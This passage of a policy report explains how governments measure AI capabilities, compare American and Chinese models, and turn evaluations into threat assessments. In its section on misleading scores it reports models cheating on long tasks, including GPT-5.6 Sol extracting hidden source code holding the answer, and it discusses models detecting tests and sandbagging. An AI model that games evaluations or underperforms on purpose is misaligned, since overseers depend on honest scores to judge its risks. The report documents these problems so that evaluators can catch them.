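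Another model scores 87. Its interval, calculated the same way, runs from 79% to 92% and overlaps heavily with the first model's. The interval for the difference between the models runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the model with the higher score could easily be the weaker one. With scores like these, each model would have to answer roughly 600 questions for a four-point gap to be statistically significant. Evaluators can often use fewer questions if they give both models the same test and compare the answers question by question.

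Realistic hacking tasks cost much more to build than quiz questions, so samples are usually small, and tuning leaves even fewer tasks for the final score. The Network suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators use 70–80% of their items to adjust prompts and settings and keep the rest unseen until the final scoring. An institute with 100 tasks would then have at most 30 left. If the model completed 25 of them, its score would again be 83%, but the interval would run from 66% to 93%.

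The confidence interval around a test score reflects only the random variation in which questions the evaluators chose. It doesn't account for errors caused by a poor prompt or a leaked test, so a large test can produce a narrow interval around a wrong score.

### Three measures of progress

A government following AI development abroad also has to compare models that took different tests in different years. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by putting many tests on one scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the researchers borrowed a statistical model from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability, C. Each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

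1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capability and difficulty values together from the available results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Every other model's score has a 90% interval.

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain represents about four months' progress.

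A gain of that size may barely show on a single test. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the tests in the index, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. By the formula, moving from 169 to 174 should raise a model's score from 87% to 91% on WeirdML and from 99.3% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI. The four-point gain on WeirdML would be as hard to distinguish from chance as the gap in the Canadian example, and ARC-AGI is no longer useful for comparing models this strong. Because the index combines many tests, it can detect improvements that none of them would show alone.

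The scores can change after publication. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier put Astra at 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's score later rose to 169, probably because Epoch refitted the index to new data, and this three-point revision is larger than the original lead. A single number also hides differences between subjects. In Lee's breakdown, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An official worried about cyberattacks would care more about the software engineering score.

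METR measures AI capability in human working time, which is easier to picture. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take a human expert two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the person would, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone.

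METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since been quicker. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's latest update, in November 2026, added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

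Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, by METR's figures, the best public models in early 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, but only about an hour and a half at 80%.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any individual estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

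AI ability may not progress steadily even if the doubling time of AI time horizons is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The main measure also uses tasks that a computer can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But newer models had moved from clearly below METR's standard to borderline within a year.

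The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, tracks particular dangers, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, instead of general ability. It draws on the institute's own tests of more than 30 models. Models completed about a tenth of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and half in 2025, and the length of hacking tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the length would have nearly tripled in the year since. Of the three measures, this one comes closest to what a threat assessment needs, but outsiders can't repeat the tests that the institute ran on unreleased models.

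### Testing the same model in several countries

If governments are to rely on each other's evaluations, two institutes testing the same model should get similar results. The Network has run joint exercises to find out how to achieve this. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, for its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in different languages.

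An exercise published in July 2025 moved on to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also taking part. The United States isn't listed. The institutes tested for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. They wanted to improve their methods, not to rank models. One concern was that checking only an agent's final answer can miss dangerous steps it took to get there.

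Institutes can get different results for the same model because they test it under different conditions. One may count a task as solved only if the model succeeds on the first attempt, while another counts it if the model succeeds within five attempts. A model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt would then score 20% at one institute and 67% at the other. The companies that host models can also cause differences, because some run compressed copies or limit how much text the model can take in. Results also depend on reasoning effort, prompts and the choice of grader, according to the Network's guidance.

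METR observed one of these effects when it replaced its testing software and ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new systems. The estimated horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Most of the differences could have been chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old system, probably because its scaffold suited them. Two institutes that build their tests separately should expect larger gaps, since even one team got different results from the same tasks.

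### The July 2026 guidance

The Network wrote its guidance partly to make evaluations more comparable. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its launch in Seoul, where members met alongside a machine-learning conference.

Evaluators should mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but they needn't always use the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability, so evaluators who want to know the most that each model can do should tune the prompts for each one and record every change.

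Under the guidance, evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with its version, its host and all settings. They should start with small trial runs and read some of the transcripts, especially where the model failed, because an average score can hide a formatting error or a quiet refusal. If another AI model does the marking, people should mark a sample too and check that the results agree.

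The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers only existing automated tests, either multiple-choice or open-ended. It leaves out building new tests, interpreting results, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and agents. The network-intrusion test described above would mostly fall outside its scope, though many of the same practices apply. The Network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

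Agreeing on methods also doesn't settle how to report results. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says members agreed that headline findings should be understandable to non-specialists, but not on how flexible a common report template should be. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) adds that people use models inside applications that have their own data, tools and filters, and that test results from different applications are hard to compare.

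### How a score can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. An institute may have a few weeks and a modest budget to test a model, while the model's users will have months to find better prompts and tools. An institute that reports that a model failed should therefore say how much effort it put into elicitation.

If a test is public, its questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without being able to solve new problems. The Canadian institute recommends keeping a large share of each test private, because developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. But this secrecy makes international work harder, since other governments can't check the withheld questions.

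Strong models also reach or approach the maximum score on existing tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A perfect score shows that the model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do. Harder tests take time to build, partly because people have to do the same tasks for comparison. To time ten people on a 40-hour task, an institute has to pay for ten working weeks.

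Cheating has become a serious problem for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Metavert reports that METR had earlier found at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

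A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Evaluators sometimes see this in its written reasoning. The Network warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure this. The problem is worst for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model would obey a criminal, but it can affect capability scores too.

A model that deliberately performs worse than it could is often said to be sandbagging. A developer might train a model to sandbag so that it stays below a legal limit, or the model might learn that high scores lead to restrictions. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations, and that it had improved the automated monitors it uses to catch models that do this. Further training on similar tasks may reveal a hidden ability, but evaluators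 can't train a model through an ordinary customer account.

The second International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, found an "evaluation gap" between some test results and performance in real settings, according to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*. For a government worried about dangerous capabilities, a falsely low score is more serious than a falsely high one. A high score may prompt unnecessary precautions, but somebody will usually investigate it, whereas nobody has a reason to recheck a low score.

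### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer account | What the released product does with its safeguards on | Whether a refusal conceals an ability; often the full reasoning |
| Published weights | What the model can do after further training or with its safeguards removed | The developer's newer, unpublished models |
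| Privileged pre-deployment access | What the model can do without safeguards, and how it reasons | Whatever the developer chooses not to provide |
| No access | Only indirect signs, such as chips, publications and staff accounts | Any test result of its own |

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how privileged access can help evaluators. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The raw reasoning helps evaluators spot cheating and notice when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The railfree version helps them tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. In return for this access, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

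Customer access also creates a security problem for governments, because an institute testing a foreign company's model has to send its questions to that company's servers, and some questions, such as one about a secret weakness in a power grid, are sensitive. METR requires the hosts that run open-source models on its private tasks to keep none of the data. When a model's weights are published, a government can run the whole test on its own machines, which is one reason Chinese open-weight models have been easier for the American institute to examine than closed ones would be.

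An institute with no access can only estimate, from a developer's chips and published research, what it could have built.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, and may never release some of them. A foreign government can't buy access to an unreleased model or download its weights, so all three measures of progress may give it an out-of-date picture of the frontier.

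METR had some access to internal models for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to Metavert, METR judged that companies' best internal models probably had 50% horizons of 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for public ones. The true gap may have been wider, because METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable at the time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, even a model six months ahead of the public frontier can handle tasks about three times as long, and one a year ahead can handle tasks ten times as long.

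Internal models can also speed up the development of their successors. METR studied this inside one company for several months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

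Other governments can't check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial and security concern, especially when a rival state could read the evidence. METR also had the company's consent, which a developer working secretly for its own government would have no reason to give.

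Disclosure laws give governments little information about unreleased models, since the EU's notification duty covers only models meant for the European market and California's summaries of internal risks go to a state office. A government that sees only released models should treat their scores as a lower bound on the developer's capabilities.

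## Turning measurements into threat assessments

A high score on a dangerous task is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't establish that anyone can cause harm with it. According to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the think tank CNAS, DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. Yet IFP notes that, as of mid-2025, the measured effect of AI on novices' ability to create biological weapons was not significant.

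To turn the score into a threat assessment, analysts have to ask who can use the model, what those people want, which steps towards harm would still be difficult, what defences exist, and how soon any of this could change.

### One cyber threat, from score to judgement

Officials may want to know whether criminals could use Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, to break into company networks. A week after the release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack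 in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 40%. But a criminal doesn't need a reliable tool. If the true rate is 10%, someone who attacks ten similar networks has a 65% chance of breaking into at least one.

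K3 is the weaker model, but it is more worrying in some ways because access to it is less restricted. The two institutes had to switch off the safeguards on the American companies' public models for the test, and the US government restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that marked a jump in cyber capability in 2026. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which it could not recall them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

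Testing K3 can't reveal what its users intend. Criminals who extort companies have an obvious motive, and police can learn from past attacks which groups are active. A state's hackers may have less use for K3 if they secretly have something better.

Criminals would still find several steps difficult. The simulated attack started with the model already inside the network, so they would have to find their own way in. The network had no defenders watching it, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path to the target. In a separate test on 41 weaknesses in Chrome, K3 never gained the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, which was the most serious result. The most capable models did so on an average of 20.

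A company with security staff and up-to-date software therefore has much better protection than the test network had, while a small firm may not. Defenders can also use stronger models to find weaknesses before attackers do. IFP proposes a three-year national programme to do this for open-source software, but an analyst can't count the programme as a defence while it is only a proposal.

The answer will soon be out of date. IFP estimates that AI cyber capabilities double about every five months. In August, it expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare.

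An assessment might conclude that criminals who already have network access could probably use K3 against some small, poorly defended companies, and that well-defended networks are probably safe from K3 itself. It should add that the second judgement could be out of date by early 2027. These conclusions are more useful to a minister than the average of 17 steps, and they give critics more to dispute.

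### When compute and test results disagree

Analysts can't test a model before it exists, so early warning has to come from monitoring compute. As calculated earlier, a 400 MW site full of AI chips could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 100 days. If analysts see the site start up in March, they know a model trained on that scale could exist by the middle of June. Officials can use those months to strengthen defences or ask the developer for access, although the chips may turn out to be serving customers rather than training a model.

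Test results can then show that the compute figures were misleading. Most estimates from tests put Chinese developers four to eight months behind American ones, while an analyst who looked only at chips might put them two years behind. Epoch AI's chip estimates imply that the United States has received about seven times as much new AI compute as China since 2022, which is roughly two years' growth at the recent worldwide rate.

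Analysts can use the discrepancy to decide where to look next. Chinese developers may be renting more chips abroad than anyone has counted, using their chips more efficiently, or distilling American models, as the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing. Rental records would help them assess the first possibility, and published research would help with the second.

Compute can also give analysts reason to doubt that a model's low test score reflects the best its developer can do. If the developer has enough chips for an exceptionally large model but offers only a mediocre one, a big training run may have failed, or the company may be keeping a better model to itself.

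### How far one sign should move an estimate

Evidence about a secret project usually arrives in pieces, none of them conclusive. Bayes' rule gives a way of combining them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies* (2014) uses the same formula to assess whether a scientist has fabricated data.

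Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a state is running an undeclared frontier project. They then learn that many chips are missing from its declared data centres. They judge that this would happen in 60% of cases with such a project and 10% of cases without one, so the missing chips are six times more likely if the project exists. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%.

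Among 100 such states, 10 would have a secret project, and 6 of those would have missing chips. Of the 90 states without a project, 9 would also have missing chips. So 6 of the 15 states with missing chips, or 40%, would have a project.

Now an informant with no connection to the chip records reports that leading researchers have moved to an unnamed military institute. If this sign is also six times more likely when there is a project than when there isn't, the odds rise to 36:9, a probability of 80%.

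The result depends heavily on how often the sign appears for innocent reasons. If poor bookkeeping meant that half of all states without a project had missing chips, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, and the first sign would raise the estimate from 10% to about 12%. Finding all the chips at the declared sites would also be evidence, and with the original figures it would lower the estimate to about 5%.

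Analysts can easily count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose the second sign is a newspaper article about the missing chips, and the reporter relied on the same customs data as the analysts. The article would be just as likely whether or not there was a project, so the estimate should stay at 40%. An analyst who treated the article as independent evidence would report 80%. If the reporter had also done original work, the article might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would justify 50%.

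*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives in science, describes mathematically how observations that share a source provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, and how adding more eventually contributes almost nothing. Allied governments are particularly likely to overcount their evidence, because two of them may hear the same informant's story by different routes and each take the other's report as confirmation. An agency can guard against this by recording the original source of every item.

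The ratios are matters of judgement. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, criticised forensic experts who give a court a single ratio as if Bayes' rule required it. They argued that the rule describes how people should revise their own beliefs, and does not justify an expert passing a number to another decision-maker without stating its uncertainty. They recommended showing how the answer changes under different reasonable assumptions. If each of the two signs could be anywhere from three to 12 times more likely if a project exists, the final estimate ranges from 50% to 94%. A minister who started at 1% rather than 10% would reach only 27% with the original ratios.

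The starting probability of a secret project therefore deserves as much debate as the evidence. Chip records help to establish whether such a project is possible. Koopmanschap and Barten could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. They thought that further work would account for much of the rest but leave about a million missing, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a forecast, made for a hypothetical US–China deal, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute in the year before the deal without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. Neither figure shows that a secret project is likely, but both are good reasons not to start with a probability near zero.

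### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST in the US Commerce Department, has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models.

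CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five fields, and fixed the list before seeing the results. It ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check for errors. Two of the tests, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, were not public. In PortBench, a model rewrites programs in another programming language, while ARC-AGI-2 measures abstract reasoning.

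| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
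| Rewriting programs (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

CAISI combined the results with a statistical method similar to the one behind Epoch's index. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of DeepSeek's model. On a task where DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

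CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only two months. Both sets of scores may be accurate. Companies tend to report tests that their models do well on, and public tests may have leaked into the model's training data.

The next evaluation was more favourable to a Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. Its overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability matched that of one released four months earlier. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it. It usually refused openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when the evaluators simply gave it a weakness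 to exploit. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The main objection to these evaluations is that the evaluator has an interest in the result. The Commerce Department also administers the controls on chip exports to Chinese companies, and IFP wants CAISI to help inform export policy. The 2025 evaluation looked partly like a commercial comparison because it included adoption among DeepSeek's shortcomings. The Chinese editors who introduced the CNAS translation complained more broadly that American reports of security threats from Chinese AI serve to lobby the US government to suppress China.

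CAISI's methods address some of this criticism. CAISI chose its tests in advance, published its settings and reported results that favoured Chinese models, including that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Researchers anywhere can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, but not the private ones, which account for much of the gap. CAISI's case would be stronger if a country with less at stake ran the private tests. The joint test with Britain provided some outside checking, though Britain is a close American ally.

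China also can't easily examine American models in return. The leading ones are closed, and their developers block access from China, as Lohn (2026) noted in testimony to a congressional commission.

CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release. The assessment of K3 took a week and covered only part of the usual cyber tests, and the assessment of GLM-5.2 took about three weeks. A three-day assessment could cover safeguards and a few automated tests, but it would probably miss abilities that take longer to bring out.

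### How far behind are Chinese models?

Some estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are in months and others are in percentages. Epoch AI measures the gap in months by checking when American models reached the score that Chinese models have now, and it compares open-weight and closed models in a similar way. Percentage estimates compare test scores on the same date. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later figure.

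| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models in 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, reported by The Decoder | Open and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
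| CNAS, reported by Huxiu | Chinese and American models | 3 to 12 months |
| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | Top models, April 2026 report | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Top models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top models | About 3% |

A 3% gap, which suggests near parity, depends almost entirely on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points in competition mathematics, where both scored close to the maximum, and by 34 points on PortBench. GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, but scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

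A lag in months is easier to use in planning, though it also depends on definitions. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an earlier American score exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 155 today, and American models scored 153 eight months ago and 158 five months ago. The lag is eight months if the analyst uses the lower American score, five if the analyst uses the higher one, and about seven if the analyst draws a straight line between them. scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines to both countries' models.

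The amount of time a capability gap represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. In Epoch AI's figures, the gap between open-weight and closed models averages four months, which corresponds to eight points on its index. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year that Epoch calculates, the frontier would take about seven months to gain eight points. It has probably been moving faster than that, so the same gap now represents less time.

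The estimates in months mostly fall between four and eight, but they are not fully independent. Epoch and CAISI use similar statistics and some of the same public tests, and all the estimates are based on released models. It is also uncertain whether the gap is closing or widening. The percentages suggest that it has been closing, but *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

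A government deciding how fast to fix its networks should plan for the short end of the range, because it loses little by finishing early. The average would be a better guide to whether a long-term policy, such as export controls, is having an effect.

None of these figures shows what China is trying to achieve. Lohn warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on having the most advanced model. Chinese companies' models already undercut American services on price, and even large American firms use these models because they can run them on their own servers. A country competing this way could stay eight months behind indefinitely and still gain a great deal of influence.

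### Choosing warning signs in advance

Analysts who decide what counts as alarming only after they see it can justify almost any conclusion. To avoid this, intelligence agencies list in advance the events that would probably precede a threat, then watch for them. This method is called indications and warning, and IFP recommends that American agencies apply it to Chinese AI development.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains. The most informative candidates are held by the developers themselves, such as the share of code that AI writes, the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, and the kinds of research problem that staff delegate to the agents. A government can ask its own companies for this information, but for a foreign developer it usually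 has to rely on outside signs, such as those in this illustrative list.

| Warning sign | Level agreed in advance | Innocent explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing chips | 50,000 H100-equivalents absent from declared sites | Resale, storage, poor records |
| Unexplained power use | More than 100 MW at a site with no declared purpose | Other computing, heavy industry |
| Movement of researchers | 30 leading specialists stop publishing within six months | A new company, commercial secrecy |
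| Open-weight hacking ability | A model completes the 32-step network attack in half its attempts | Leaked test material, an unusually easy test |

Agreeing on the level in advance keeps officials from lowering it when they are nervous or raising it when a warning would be inconvenient. They can use the column of innocent explanations to estimate the likelihood ratio. Each sign also needs someone responsible for it and a planned response. The hacking sign, for instance, might trigger an urgent notice to small companies, whichever country the model comes from.

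Power use may be easier to hide than some other signs of a secret AI project. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce about as much power as 100,000 H100s need, so a state might run a hidden site without drawing on the public grid. Scher suggests that agencies first identify the people and organisations most likely to run a secret project, then check financial records for hiring and chip rentals, and interview researchers and people close to them.

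A list can't reassure people who haven't seen it, but publishing all of it would show rivals exactly what to conceal. Governments could publish the general categories and keep the levels and methods secret.

### False alarms, misses and races

Even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose officials screen 1,000 companies, ten of which are hiding a large project, using a sign that appears in 60% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones. The sign will flag six guilty companies and 99 innocent ones. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) discusses the same problem in academic publishing, where editors look for forbidden use of AI. It recommends letting investigators answer "insufficient evidence" and reporting the starting assumptions and missing evidence along with the final probability.

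How sure officials need to be depends on what they plan to do. If F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real project, acting makes sense when the probability exceeds:

F / (F + M)

If missing a real project would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should act once the probability that the project is real reaches 10%. This might apply to ordering more satellite images, which harms nobody if the suspicion is wrong. If a false public accusation would do four times as much harm as staying silent about a real project, they should wait for 80%. In the worked example, the first sign would justify a closer look, but officials would consider an accusation only after the second. These harm ratios are rough guesses, but officials who write them down have to admit which error they fear more.

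The formula can leave out an important consequence of false alarms, their effect on the rival. Suppose country A estimates that country B is four to 12 months behind and tells its developers to plan for four. They order more chips and shorten their safety testing. B's analysts see the orders, conclude that A is racing and advise their government to speed up. In their next assessment, A's analysts correctly report that B has accelerated, but A's first estimate helped cause it.

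People who want faster AI development may also distort the estimate. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how the US government might run a single national project to build very advanced AI, recommends that a body separate from the developers track rivals' progress. The developers would otherwise have a reason to exaggerate that progress to justify moving faster. The same body would plan for crises such as the theft of a model's weights, a rival's military threats or a pause in American development.

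### The intelligence chief's task force

In the United States, the official who oversees the intelligence agencies now has a leading role in AI policy. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, would head it with Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Its work therefore extends beyond foreign threats. Two weeks later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described Clayton as guiding the administration's approach.

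IFP had proposed more specific changes to intelligence work in August. It wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI to set up a joint team on Chinese technology, combining human sources, intercepted communications and counterintelligence. The team's analysts would see the raw material from all three agencies, and outside AI specialists would help them interpret it. IFP also wants the agencies to track large quantities of compute abroad, much as they track nuclear material in support of international inspectors. These remain recommendations, and the agencies do not publish enough to show how much of this they already do.

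Putting an intelligence chief in charge makes assessments less likely to go unused when decisions are made. But Clayton now helps to set policy for American developers while overseeing the agencies that judge how close their rivals are. This conflict of interest is milder than the one in a national AI project, because Clayton isn't building a model. Still, any administration reluctant to slow its own companies has a reason to prefer the more alarming estimates of rivals' progress. Congress and allied governments can at least compare the secret estimates with public ones from Epoch and the British institute.

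## Using monitoring to support licences across borders

An official deciding on a licence application has to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions, even if analysts are unsure. If the developer, its chips and its customers are in different countries, the official also depends on other governments' records.

### Four kinds of permission

A government could require permission to train a model, to release it, to export chips or model weights, or to sell a foreign model on its market.

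| Permission | Who decides | Evidence the decision needs | If the evidence proves wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train | Regulator in the developer's country, or where the chips are | Planned compute, site security, a forecast of dangerous abilities | Officials can halt the run, but the developer loses time and money |
| Release | Regulator in the developer's country | Capability evaluations, tests of safeguards | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |
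| Export chips or weights | Exporting country | Buyer, destination, intended use | The exporter can stop later shipments, but can't retrieve copied weights and rarely gets chips back |
| Sell a foreign model | Country where the customers are | Tests of the version on sale, incident reports | The regulator can order the seller out, and customers need a replacement |

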